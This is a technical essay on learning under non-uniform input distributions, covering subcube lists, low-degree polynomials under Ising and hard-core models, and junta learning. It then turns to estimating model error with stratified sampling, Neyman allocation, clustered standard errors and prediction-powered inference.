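A distribution can be simple on a modest number of subcubes that are not the leaves of any tree. Filmus, Hirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Irreducible Subcube Partitions*, give a small example with three binary features:

000, 111, ?01, 1?0, 01?

A question mark means that the feature is free. Each of the eight inputs is in exactly one of these five subcubes. The first question in a tree fixes one feature in every leaf, but each of the three features is free in one of the subcubes. So no tree can have these subcubes as its leaves, and a tree would have to split at least one of them.

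With three features, the extra cut makes little difference. Blanc and colleagues use a function called TRIBES, an OR of ANDs over separate groups of features, to show that trees can need to fix many more features than subcubes do. Take 16 features in four groups of four, and suppose an input is twice as likely if at least one group is entirely +1. When such a group exists, its four features determine the input's probability. When none exists, every group contains a −1, and one −1 from each group determines the probability, which again takes four features. So 4 + 4^4 = 260 subcubes of codimension 4 cover all the inputs, and the distribution is uniform within each subcube. A tree with exactly uniform leaves needs depth 16, because in the worst case the input's probability depends on the last feature checked.

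At depth 16 each leaf would hold a single input, so a learner would have nothing to generalise from. Each subcube of codimension 4 contains at least 5% of deployment inputs, so a sample of 20,000 would give the learner about 1,000 or more examples in each.

These subcubes overlap, so a model built from them needs a rule for inputs that belong to several. Blanc and colleagues use an ordered list of subcubes, each paired with the model trained there, and answer a new input with the model for the first subcube that contains it.

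Choosing the list is harder than choosing a tree. A tree can be built recursively because the two answers to each question divide the problem into separate parts, but overlapping subcubes do not divide it this way. Blanc and colleagues instead treat the choice as a set-cover problem, where the aim is to cover all the elements of a set with few of the available subsets. Here the elements are test examples and the subsets are subcubes whose models do well on them. The greedy method repeatedly adds a subcube that covers many of the remaining examples while adding few mistakes.

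The greedy list may be about three times as long as the best one. If 32 good subcubes cover the test sample, at least one of them covers 1/32 or more of what remains at each step. Ignoring mistakes, 95 steps therefore reduce the uncovered share to below 5%. The longer list also requires more test data, because there are more possible lists than trees. With 68 million subcubes to choose from, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 343,000 test examples for lists of 95 entries, compared with 25,000 for trees of depth 5.

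### What the guarantee covers

The lifter does not contradict the proof that no algorithm can determine from ordinary samples whether a shallow tree exists, because the tree it returns need not describe the deployment distribution. If fraud depended on only one feature and the base learner found that feature in every subcube, all the trees would have zero test error and the algorithm could return any of them. A low test error therefore shows that the models are accurate, but not that the inputs in the leaves are uniform.

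The guarantee of an error below 4ε applies only if a suitable tree of depth d exists, but the testing part of the proof requires no assumption about the deployment distribution. With 25,000 test examples, the reported error is within five percentage points of the deployment error at 95% confidence, even if every tree is a bad fit. The team couldn't identify the cause of a high error from this test, though, because d might be too small, the target might lie outside the class, or no small decomposition might exist.

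The theorem does not settle whether real data usually have one, which is an empirical question. In their later paper on samplable distributions, Blanc and colleagues call for a better understanding of how real-world distributions are structured, so that learning algorithms can exploit that structure.

The lifter's guarantee, like any PAC guarantee, does not cover a model that someone has already trained. To get the guarantee, a mail provider with a filter in service would have to collect new labelled messages, train millions of models and replace the filter with the result. The provider could measure the error of its current filter to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, with 738 labelled messages, far fewer than a search over trees would need.

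## What happens when the inputs are correlated and no small partition exists?

Suppose an input is a chain of 1,000 binary features, each +1 or −1. The first is a fair coin flip, and each later feature agrees with the one before it with probability 0.6. Neighbours agree only slightly more often than independent coin flips would, but the effect adds up over 999 pairs. The KL divergence of the chain from the uniform distribution is 20.1 nats, so a tester who reweighted uniform test items would need roughly 540 million of them. A fixed model that is wrong exactly when 550 or more of the pairs agree has an error of about 0.08% on uniform inputs and about 99.9% on the chain.

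Dividing up the inputs doesn't help either. In the decision tree leaf that contains the input with every feature at +1, flipping any feature the tree left free breaks one or two agreements and makes the input less likely, so the leaf isn't uniform. The tree therefore has to test all 1,000 features on that path, the maximum possible depth. With a base learner for product distributions, the tree could fix every second feature, since the others are then independent. That still takes depth 500, and the 2025 lifter was already impractical for 1,000 features at depth 5.

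Even so, many classes of functions are provably almost as easy to learn on the chain as on uniform inputs. The learner fits a polynomial to labelled examples from the chain, without any partition or reweighting.

### Fitting a low-degree polynomial

The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan has a version that runs on any distribution. The learner finds the polynomial of degree at most r that best fits the labels of its examples, then predicts with the sign of that polynomial. It can measure fit by squared error or, for agnostic learning, by absolute error. Neither requires information about the input distribution. With 1,000 features, the polynomial has 1,001 coefficients at degree 1, about 500,000 at degree 2 and about 167 million at degree 3.

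The original proof depends on the input distribution. It expands the target function as a sum of parities and drops the terms above degree r. Under uniform inputs the parities are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error from dropping terms is the sum of their squared coefficients. On the chain, the dropped terms can add up to a much larger error. Suppose they are the 999 products x₁x₂, x₂x₃, …, each with coefficient 0.01. Their sum has a mean square of 0.1 under uniform inputs. On the chain, each product averages 0.2, so the sum averages 2.0 and its mean square is 4.1. With labels of ±1, an error that large makes the truncated polynomial useless.

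A learner that fits its polynomial to data from the chain could raise the constant term by 2.0, which would cut the mean squared error to about 0.096. A good low-degree polynomial can therefore exist even when the truncated sum is a bad one, but proving that it exists is difficult. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* explains that the standard proofs need an explicit formula for a set of uncorrelated functions, and nobody has one for most correlated distributions.

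### Noise sensitivity

A different way to show that a function is close to a low-degree polynomial is to measure how easily its output changes. Draw an input x from D and erase each feature independently with probability δ. Then redraw the erased features from D, given the values of the features that remain, and call the result y. The noise sensitivity of f is

NS_δ(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(y)].

Here are approximate values for δ = 1%, when about ten of the 1,000 features are erased.

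| Function | Uniform inputs | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The value of one feature in the middle | 0.50% | 0.46% |
| Whether most features are +1 | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| The product of all 1,000 features | 50% | 50% |

Under uniform inputs, a parity of k features is certain to keep its value only if none of them is erased, which has probability (1 − δ)^k, or 0.7% for k = 500 and δ = 1%. Otherwise, its new value is a fair coin flip. If high-degree parities made up much of a function, its output would change often. A function with low noise sensitivity must therefore be close to a low-degree polynomial. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio used this argument in 2004 to learn combinations of linear classifiers from uniform inputs.

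On the chain, noise mixes parities of different degrees as well as shrinking them, so the simple calculation fails. For example, the average value of x₂ given its two neighbours is 0.19(x₁ + x₃), so erasing x₂ from the product x₁x₂ turns the product into 0.19 + 0.19x₁x₃ on average.

In *MCMC Learning*, Kanade and Mossel (2013) first tried to extend uniform-distribution learning to Markov random fields. These are distributions in which each feature depends directly only on its neighbours in some graph, as on the chain. The noise they used redraws one feature at a time, a process called Glauber dynamics. They replaced the parities with the eigenfunctions of this process, which are the functions that the noise shrinks without otherwise changing.

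But little is known about those eigenfunctions. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* points out that Kanade and Mossel had to assume that the eigenvalues fall into well-separated clusters. They could check this numerically only in small cases, such as a ring of ten features. They also needed a suitable set of functions to start from.

In *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde, Moitra and Vasilyan keep the polynomials and use the erasing noise defined above. Their proof starts from the fact that, for every distribution, a function g is uncorrelated with all polynomials of degree below r exactly when its average is zero given the values of any fewer than r features. So if fewer than r features survive the noise, they do not help predict g. The proof must then show that noise also makes g hard to predict when more than r features survive.

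### The pinned Poincaré condition

This can fail when features are strongly correlated. If two features are always equal, erasing one of them has no effect, because the other determines its value. The paper rules out such cases with the pinned Poincaré condition. To pin a distribution is to fix some of its features at particular values. The condition requires a constant α between 0 and 1 such that, however we pin the distribution, every function h of the free features satisfies

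Var(h) ≤ (1/α) × Σᵢ E[Var(h | all features except i)].

The left-hand side measures how much h varies overall. Each term on the right measures how much h varies when feature i is redrawn with the others fixed. The condition therefore requires that changes to single features account for a reasonable share of the overall variation.

For independent features, α = 1. For two balanced features that agree with probability 0.6, the sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 2.4. Redrawing each feature separately contributes 0.96, for a total of 1.92, so α is at most 1.92/2.4 = 0.8. If they agree with probability 0.99, α is at most 0.02.

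To check the condition for the whole chain, we can write the chain as an Ising model. The probability of an input x in such a model is proportional to

exp(½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢxᵢ).

A positive Aᵢⱼ pushes features i and j to agree, and a negative one pushes them to differ. The external field hᵢ pushes feature i towards one value. On the chain, Aᵢⱼ is 0.203 for neighbours and zero for other pairs, and every hᵢ is zero. Dobrushin's classical condition requires that, for each feature i, the sum of tanh|Aᵢⱼ| over the other features j is less than 1. On the chain, each of a feature's two neighbours contributes 0.2, for a total of 0.4. The pinned Poincaré condition then holds with α of at least 0.6.

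Under the pinned Poincaré condition, the decay theorem says that for any g uncorrelated with all polynomials of degree below r,

E[g(x)g(y)] ≤ (1 − δ)^(c r^β) × E[g(x)²],

where y is the noisy copy of x. The left-hand side would equal E[g(x)²] if noise never changed g. For independent features, c and β are both 1. The pinned Poincaré condition alone gives β = α, so the protection grows slowly with the degree. An extra assumption raises β to 1. It is enough that each feature has a bounded number of neighbours, or that the distribution is an Ising model in which the values of |Aᵢⱼ| for each feature have a bounded sum. With two neighbours per feature and α = 0.6, the theorem gives c = 0.13 for the chain.

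The proof erases each feature at a random time and tracks how well the surviving features predict g. Late in the process, any group that still carries information about g has at least r features. A group is useful only if all its features survive, so predictability falls at a relative rate of at least r.

For independent features, the rate was at least as high earlier on, but for correlated features it may have been lower, because different features can reveal overlapping information about g. The pinned Poincaré condition limits this overlap to 1/α − 1 times the information the features reveal separately. This bound is enough except near the start, when few features have been erased. If each feature has few neighbours, most erased features at that stage have no erased neighbour, so they are independent of the other erased features and their information doesn't overlap.

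The decay theorem leads to a bound on the approximation error. If p is the best least-squares polynomial of degree below r, then

E|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ 2NS_δ(f) + (1 − δ)^(c r^β/2).

A function with low noise sensitivity on D is therefore close to a low-degree polynomial on D. Theorists have bounded the noise sensitivity of many classes of functions, but mostly for uniform inputs.

### Transferring noise sensitivity from uniform inputs

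For Ising models, *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* shows that those earlier bounds are enough. Suppose a class of functions is closed under restrictions, as in the lifting theorems, and also under swapping +1 and −1 in any feature. Let ‖A‖ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of interactions, and let

C = 2Φ(−√(2‖A‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ up to C/2, the highest noise sensitivity of any function in the class at rate δ under the Ising model is at most the highest at rate 2δ/C under uniform inputs. On the chain, ‖A‖ is about 0.41 and C is about 0.37, so 1% noise is no worse than 5.4% noise on uniform inputs. The noise sensitivity of linear classifiers under uniform inputs is at most of order √δ, so their bound becomes about 2.3 times as large.

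The factor of 2 comes from an argument by Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer about product distributions. To sample from a product distribution, one can draw two inputs from it and flip a fair coin for each feature to decide which input supplies its value. If the two inputs agree on a feature, its value is fixed; otherwise, the coin determines it. As a function of the coins, which are uniform, f is therefore a restricted version of itself, possibly with some features reversed. Noise on the product distribution then corresponds to twice as much noise on the coins.

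The factor of C comes from the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, a technique from physics that rewrites an Ising model as a mixture of product distributions. We can sample an input and add Gaussian noise to a weighted combination of its features. The features are independent conditional on the noisy result.

Publishing these numbers reveals something about the features, so the proof has to bound how much. The numbers can be generated from noisy readings of the features, one for each. Each reading is drawn from one bell curve if the feature is +1 and another if it is −1, and the two curves share a fraction C of their area. A reading from the shared part reveals nothing about the feature. Publishing all the readings therefore reveals no more than publishing each feature exactly with probability 1 − C and hiding it otherwise. Hiding features at random is the same as the erasing noise, so the proof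 can compare the noise sensitivity of the mixture with that of its parts.

### What this does to running times

Together, these results give running times close to the best known for uniform inputs. The tilde notation in the table omits logarithmic factors, and the constants in the exponents of the last column depend on α and the strength of the interactions.

| Target functions | Uniform inputs | Ising models that meet the conditions |
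|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers, agnostic | n^O(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of m linear classifiers | n^O(log(m+1)/ε²) | n^Õ(log(m+1)/ε²) |
| Monotone functions | n^O(√n/ε) | n^Õ(√n/ε) |
| Polynomial-size circuits of depth d | n^(log^O(d)(n/ε)) | n^(log^O(d)(n/ε)) |

The last row includes DNF formulas, which are circuits of depth 2. For a DNF formula of polynomial size, the polynomial's degree needs to be only of order log n × log(1/ε), so learning takes quasipolynomial time. Under general distributions, a broad family of algorithms that learn only from correlations with the labels provably takes time exponential in n^(1/3) for DNF formulas, which is evidence that some assumption about the distribution is needed.

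Linear classifiers appear in the agnostic setting because they are easy to learn when a linear classifier fits the labels exactly. Circuits need a separate proof because bounds on their noise sensitivity are too weak to give the last row. The proof transfers a stronger fact about shallow circuits, that their coefficients under uniform inputs shrink exponentially with degree.

These results describe how running time grows, and they are of little use for a problem with 1,000 features. Suppose the target is whether most features are +1, and we want a polynomial within 0.1 of it on average. The approximation bound guarantees this only at a degree of about 4,300 on the chain and about 920 on uniform inputs. But every function of 1,000 binary features is a polynomial of degree at most 1,000, so the guarantee is trivial for the chain and nearly trivial for uniform inputs. In practice, this target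 would be easy to learn with a polynomial of degree 1. The theorem shows that correlation multiplies the exponent by only a constant, but that constant is about five here, which makes an already impractical bound worse.

AI systems helped develop the proof in *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*. Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde, Moitra and Vasilyan report that they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for an algorithm for shallow circuits under the Dobrushin condition. They regard the link Astra found between gradual loss of information and learning as the central AI-generated insight. They then worked with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to replace Astra's proof with a simpler and stronger one.

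### The hard-core model: running a sampler backwards

The transfer theorem covers only Ising models, in which every input has positive probability. Other distributions forbid certain combinations of features. In the hard-core model, each feature records whether a site in a network is occupied, and adjacent sites can't both be occupied. An allowed arrangement with k occupied sites has probability proportional to λ^k, where λ is the fugacity. A site whose neighbours are all empty is occupied with probability λ/(1 + λ), so a higher fugacity makes the network more crowded and the correlations stronger.

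*Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to learn shallow circuits under this model. It uses a sampler, which turns independent random numbers into an arrangement of sites. The sampler starts from a fixed arrangement and visits the sites repeatedly in a fixed order, drawing a mark at each visit. With probability 1/(1 + λ) the mark is "empty", and the site becomes empty. Otherwise the mark is "try", and the site becomes occupied if all its neighbours are empty at that moment.

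The argument has three steps:

1. Combine the target function with the sampler, so that its inputs are the marks. The marks are independent, and if each site depends on only a few of them, a shallow circuit can compute the combined function. It is then close to a low-degree polynomial in the marks.
2. Build an inverse sampler, which takes an arrangement and draws marks that could have produced it. It makes the updates in reverse order and then chooses marks consistent with each change. Each mark must depend on only a few sites.
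3. Substitute the inverse sampler into the polynomial. The result is a polynomial in the sites, and its degree is still low because each mark depends on few of them.

The inverse sampler uses random numbers, but some fixed choice of them must do at least as well as the average. The learner never runs either sampler. The proof uses them only to show that a good polynomial exists, and the learner finds one by fitting a polynomial to labelled examples.

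Whether a site depends on few marks is determined by how far back we must look to find its final value. If its last mark was "empty", we are done. If it was "try", we have to find the values of its neighbours at that time, which depend on their own latest marks, and so on. Suppose each site has at most 4 neighbours and λ is 0.3. A mark is then "try" with probability 0.23, so each site we look up leads to at most 4 × 0.23 = 0.92 further lookups on average. The average search therefore ends after at most about 13 lookups. If the search for every site ends before reaching the starting arrangement, that arrangement has no effect on the outcome. The proof requires this to be very likely, because the inverse sampler assumes that the process began in a typical arrangement.

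For sites with at most Δ neighbours, the average number of further lookups is below 1 when the fugacity λ is less than 1/(Δ − 1). Feng and colleagues require this condition with a small margin. For Δ = 4, λ must be below about 0.33.

Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde, Moitra and Vasilyan had introduced the sampler-and-inverse argument for these models in the April 2026 version of their work, under different conditions. They assumed strong spatial mixing, meaning that one site's influence on another dies away with distance whatever values other sites are fixed at. For Δ = 4, this holds up to a fugacity of 1.69, about five times the limit above. But their sampler determined each site from everything within a certain distance, so they also had to assume that the number of sites within a given distance grows only polynomially with that distance. On a square grid, 221 sites lie within ten steps of a given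 site, counting the site itself. In a branching network where each site has four neighbours, the number is 118,097. Feng and colleagues don't need the growth assumption, but their condition on the fugacity is stricter.

Their method also covers Ising models with sufficiently weak interactions. With two neighbours per feature, the limit corresponds to an agreement probability of about 57%, so the chain with 60% agreement falls just outside it.

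### Functions of a few features

A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n features. Since it is a polynomial of degree at most k, the low-degree algorithm can learn it in time n^O(k). Under uniform inputs, the best known algorithm takes about n^(0.6k). The hard part is finding the relevant features. For example, if the label is x₁x₂ and the inputs are uniform, no single feature is correlated with the label.

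A small shift in the features' averages can remove that obstacle. If the features are independent but each averages 0.1 instead of zero, the covariance of x₁ with the label x₁x₂ is about 0.1, and a simple search over single features will find it. In 2008, Kalai and Teng proved a general result of this kind for product distributions with randomly perturbed frequencies.

When features are correlated, irrelevant ones can also predict the label. If the label is feature 500 of the chain, feature 501 agrees with it 60% of the time. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, solve this by measuring a feature's correlation with the label separately for each combination of its neighbours' values. Once features 500 and 502 are fixed, feature 501 is independent of all the others, so it has no correlation with the label. They prove that if the external fields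 have been randomly perturbed, a relevant feature very probably stays correlated with the label for at least one combination of its neighbours' values.

On the chain, this means computing four correlations for each of the 1,000 features. With k = 10, a brute-force search would have to consider about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten features. After finding the k relevant features, the learner can record the label for each of their 2^k combinations of values. The learner needs to know the graph, but existing algorithms can recover it from unlabelled inputs. A team can then reuse the graph for other prediction tasks on the same distribution.

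The running time is polynomial when k and the number of neighbours are at most of order log n and the interactions are bounded. The guaranteed correlation can still be tiny because it contains the factor (σ/16)^(k+2), where σ is the size of the random perturbation. For σ = 0.1 and k = 10, this factor is below 10^−26. The actual correlation may be far larger.

Kanade and Mossel had also given an algorithm for learning small juntas under Markov random fields, but it needed inputs from successive steps of a random walk. Chandrasekaran and Klivans's algorithm needs only independent examples, which are usually easier to collect from deployment.

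### Which deployment distributions qualify

Like the lifting theorems, these guarantees cover only a learner that trains on labelled deployment examples. A model already trained on uniform inputs could still fail on 99.9% of the chain. The transfer theorem carries over the noise sensitivity of a class of functions, not the error of a particular model.

The correlations must also be weak. If neighbours on the chain agree with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, α is at most about 0.025 and the constant c in the decay theorem falls below 10^−100. The theorem still formally holds, but it is useless for any realistic number of features.

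Weak correlation between every pair of features isn't enough if all of them share a cause. Suppose messages come from two groups of senders, and each of 1,000 features matches the sender's group with probability 0.6. Any two features then agree only 52% of the time, less often than neighbours on the chain do. But the sum of the features depends heavily on the group, and redrawing one feature can't change the group. The sum has a variance of 40,960, of which redrawing single features accounts for about 960, so α is at most 0.023, and it falls further as the number of features grows. In this example, the method of Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer for small mixtures of product distributions is an alternative.

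Even a small amount of duplication can violate the pinned Poincaré condition. In the earlier mixture, where 0.1% of messages are copies of one template and the rest are uniform, redrawing a single feature almost never turns a copy into an ordinary message or the reverse. With 100 features, α is below 10^−25, although the copies would barely affect a robust learner. The condition is therefore sufficient for the proof, but learning may well succeed without it.

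A team cannot confirm the condition from ordinary samples either. If inputs are uniform on a random half of all possible inputs, some pinning will leave two free features that are always equal, so no positive α works. But distinguishing this distribution from the uniform one over all inputs, for which α is 1, takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. A team would need another reason to believe the condition holds, such as knowledge of the process that generates the inputs. These papers cover models from physics and probability theory and contain no evidence that mail, medical records or other natural data satisfy their conditions.

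## How should a test set be divided and weighted once the strata are known?

A team can often measure a fixed model's error on deployment inputs more accurately than with a random sample of the same number of labels if it first divides the inputs into strata, non-overlapping groups that it tests and weights separately. The strata could be the leaves of a decision tree or ranges of the model's confidence.

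Suppose a mail provider has sorted its messages into three strata. The figures are invented.

| Stratum | Share of deployment | Filter's error | Contribution to deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender | 90% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Unknown sender, no link | 9% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Unknown sender, link | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points |

If stratum h has share W_h and error p_h, the deployment error is

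D(B) = Σ W_h p_h,

which is 2.2% here. The unweighted mean of the three errors is 17%, so a tester who forgot the weights would report almost eight times the true figure.

In practice the provider has to estimate each p_h. It draws n_h messages at random from stratum h, finds the share that the filter gets wrong, multiplies by W_h and adds up the results. On average this gives the deployment error whatever the n_h are. Let S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) be the spread of the stratum, meaning the standard deviation of the result (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) on a single message. The average of n_h results has variance S_h²/n_h, and multiplying it by W_h multiplies the variance by W_h². The draws in different strata are independent, so the variances add up:

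Variance = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h.

If the provider draws messages without replacement from a pool with N_h messages in the stratum, each term is multiplied by 1 − n_h/N_h. The calculations below assume a large pool.

### Dividing 1,000 items

The next table shows what different designs achieve with 1,000 labelled messages. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Design | Items per stratum | Standard error of deployment error | Standard error of the rare stratum's error |
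|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 900, 90, 10 | 0.46 | about 16 |
| Proportional | 900, 90, 10 | 0.44 | 15 |
| Neyman | 738, 222, 40 | 0.38 | 7.7 |
| Equal | 333 or 334 each | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| Neyman, but at least 100 per stratum | 692, 208, 100 | 0.39 | 4.9 |

Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the test items. A simple random sample does this only on average, and it has about a 7% chance of including five or fewer messages from the rare stratum. The variance of the result on one randomly drawn message is 0.0215, of which 0.0194 comes from differences within strata and 0.0021 from differences between them. Proportional allocation removes only the variance between strata, which is a tenth of the total here, so it helps little. It would help far more if the strata separated the filter's mistakes from its correct answers more cleanly.

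Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes n_h proportional to W_h S_h, so it tests more where the weight times the spread is larger. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, derive it by asking what one more item is worth. In a stratum that already has n_h items, one more reduces the variance by

W_h² S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)).

Under equal allocation, an extra message from a known sender reduces the variance of the estimate 334 times as much as one from the rare stratum. Adding each new item to the stratum where it reduces variance most produces Neyman allocation, apart from rounding. A simple random sample would need about 1,460 messages to be as accurate as Neyman allocation is with 1,000. If labels cost more in some strata than in others, the provider should divide each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per label, so a stratum with labels four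 times as expensive gets half as many as it otherwise would.

Equal allocation gives the least accurate estimate of deployment error in the table, because it puts two thirds of the labels on a tenth of the mail. But it is the best design for learning how the filter handles links from strangers. With proportional allocation, the 95% margin of error for that stratum is about 30 percentage points either way, so the provider could not tell a filter that misses 15% of such cases from one that misses 65%.

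An evaluation often needs both an overall estimate and one for the rare stratum. The last row of the table shows a compromise, in which raising the rare stratum from 40 items to 100 lowers its standard error from 7.7 points to 4.9 and increases the overall standard error by 0.01 points. Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas of this kind, because a design that optimises one average can give very few labels to a small group that matters for safety or fairness.

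### Reweighting an existing test set

A team that already has a labelled test set can sort its items into strata and apply the deployment weights, a method called post-stratification. If the set is a simple random sample of deployment, the number of items in each stratum varies by chance, which adds roughly Σ(1 − W_h)S_h²/n² to the variance of proportional allocation. With 1,000 items, post-stratification lowers the standard error to 0.44 points without any new labels, the same as for proportional allocation to two decimal places.

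Reweighting matters more when the mix of strata in the test set differs from that in deployment. If the provider's test set contains equal numbers of messages from each stratum, the filter's unweighted error is 17%. Weighting messages from known senders by 2.7 and those in the other two strata by 0.27 and 0.03 gives an error of 2.2%. This is importance weighting with one density ratio per stratum.

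Weighting a stratum by a single ratio is correct only if the test items in it resemble the deployment inputs in it. In the first example, messages with a link and an unknown sender made up 32% of the mail in both years. A tester who made them a stratum and reweighted last year's results would therefore still report an error of zero instead of 30%.

### When the weights are estimates

The calculations so far treat the shares 90%, 9% and 1% as known. Usually a team estimates them by sorting M unlabelled deployment inputs into strata and counting, which needs no correct labels. Chance variation in the counts adds about

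(1/M) × (Σ W_h p_h² − (Σ W_h p_h)²)

to the variance. The bracket is the 0.0021 that comes from differences between strata, so stratifying removes this part from the labelled sample and puts it back at a rate that depends on M. If the provider uses Neyman allocation and 10,000 unlabelled messages, the standard error is 0.39 points. With 1,000 it is 0.41. With only 100 it is 0.61, and the provider would have done better with a simple random sample. The break-even point in this example is about 325 unlabelled messages.

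Formulas for chance variation don't account for outdated weights. If the rare stratum has grown from 1% to 3% of the mail and the share from known senders has fallen by the same amount, the true error is 3.0%, but the old weights still give 2.2%. That gap is twice the standard error under Neyman allocation. More labels would not close it, but recounting the strata in recent mail would, and this again needs no labels.

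### When test items resemble each other

All these standard errors also assume independent draws. Messages from the same campaign tend to be right or wrong together, as do questions about the same passage of text, so each additional one brings less information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. For a test set of n items with scores s_i and average s̄, the clustered variance is

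ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If each item's score is unrelated to the others, the sum is close to zero. If all scores in a cluster are identical, the formula treats the cluster as a single observation.

Suppose every cluster has m items, and the scores of two items in the same cluster have correlation ρ. There are n(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each contributes ρ times the variance of a single score on average. The total variance is then the ordinary one multiplied by

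1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. If the provider's simple random sample consists of 100 campaigns with ten messages each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The standard error rises from 0.46 to 0.78 points, and the 1,000 messages are worth 357 independent ones. Labelling more messages from the same campaigns has a limit, since 100 campaigns can never be worth more than 100/0.2 = 500 independent messages. New campaigns have no such limit.

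Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the ratio between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
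| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

In MGSM, each cluster is one problem in ten translations, so a design effect of 3.5 implies a within-cluster correlation of about 0.28. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third of RACE-H's.

Several answers by one model to the same question also form a cluster. Averaging them reduces the variance due to the model's randomness, but not the variance due to the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller measured his threefold increase in standard error on DROP, where the questions share passages, but the documentation for *evalci* (2026), a Python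 library that computes clustered standard errors for evaluation results, attributes the increase to repeated answers.

Clustering can reduce precision most in a small stratum. If the 40 rare messages under Neyman allocation come from four campaigns of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each campaign, they provide about as much information as seven independent messages, and the stratum's standard error rises from 7.7 to 18 points. If one campaign sends messages in several strata, the strata's errors are not independent, so the provider has to calculate the standard error of the weighted total with messages clustered by campaign.

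### What happens when the spreads are guesses

Proportional allocation requires only the stratum weights. Neyman allocation also requires the standard deviation within each stratum, which depends on the error rate that the test is supposed to measure.

A bad guess about a stratum's error rate can raise the standard error by more than a good guess lowers it. Suppose the provider relies on the filter's own confidence scores, which imply an error rate of one in 10,000 on messages from known senders when the true rate is one in 100. If the other guesses are right, the provider tests 220, 660 and 120 messages from the three strata. The standard error is then 0.61 points, higher than for any design in the table.

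In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in image classification. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that labels images by matching them to text, on many tasks, and divided each task's images into ten strata by the predicted chance that CLIP was right. On CIFAR-10, stratified designs needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling to estimate accuracy equally well. On the Stanford Cars photos they needed about a fifth as many. On the Dmlab Frames dataset they saved no labels, because CLIP's confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong.

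Proportional allocation never did worse than simple random sampling in these experiments, as theory predicts for large strata, but Neyman allocation sometimes did. On the Pascal VOC 2007 images, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the stratum where CLIP was most confident, although CLIP made a fair number of mistakes there. The problem disappeared when Fogliato and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions and calibrated them, adjusting them to match observed accuracy. But the calibration used the correct labels for a random half of each dataset, and a team that can label only 100 examples would not have those.

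A team could instead estimate the spreads from a small labeled pilot sample, but this can go badly wrong when mistakes are rare. A sample of ten messages from known senders has a 90% chance of containing no mistakes. The estimated spread is then zero, and Neyman allocation assigns that stratum no further labels. The provider would report an error of about 1.3%, with only ten messages representing 90% of its mail.

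Morikawa and colleagues' method, TS-Neyman, is designed to prevent this. It keeps a probability distribution over the spread in each stratum and draws one value from each distribution before every new label. The label goes to the stratum where it would be most useful if the drawn values were correct. A stratum with few labels has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and receives another label.

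They tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, with a text classifier whose mistakes they already knew. They divided the comments into five equal strata by the classifier's confidence. Its error ranged from 31.2% in the least confident stratum to 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives the mean squared error of each design, relative to Neyman allocation with the true spreads.

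| Labels | Equal (here also proportional) | Spreads from a pilot, fixed | Spreads updated after each label | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 600 | 1.17 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.7 | 33.6 | 1.08 |

The two middle columns get worse as the budget grows because a stratum that looks free of mistakes early on never gets the additional labels that would reveal them. Equal allocation is never more than about 21% worse than the ideal, so trying to learn the spreads can gain only a little here and may lose a lot. TS-Neyman gets most of that gain, but people have to label items one at a time, or nearly so.

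### Few human labels and many automatic ones

An automatic judge, usually a second model, can often label a language model's answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human labels to correct the average of the judge's labels.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People rate another 200 answers and accept 70%, while the judge accepts 76% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 74%. This helps because the standard error depends on the differences between the judge's ratings and the human ratings, which vary less than the human ratings themselves. If the two disagree on 10% of answers, the standard error is 2.2 points, against 3.2 for the human ratings alone. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 420 human ratings.

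A poor automatic judge can make the estimate worse. The method therefore multiplies the judge's ratings by a factor λ, which is zero if the judge is useless. When the judge has provided many ratings, the best λ is the covariance of the human ratings and the judge's ratings divided by the variance of the judge's ratings.

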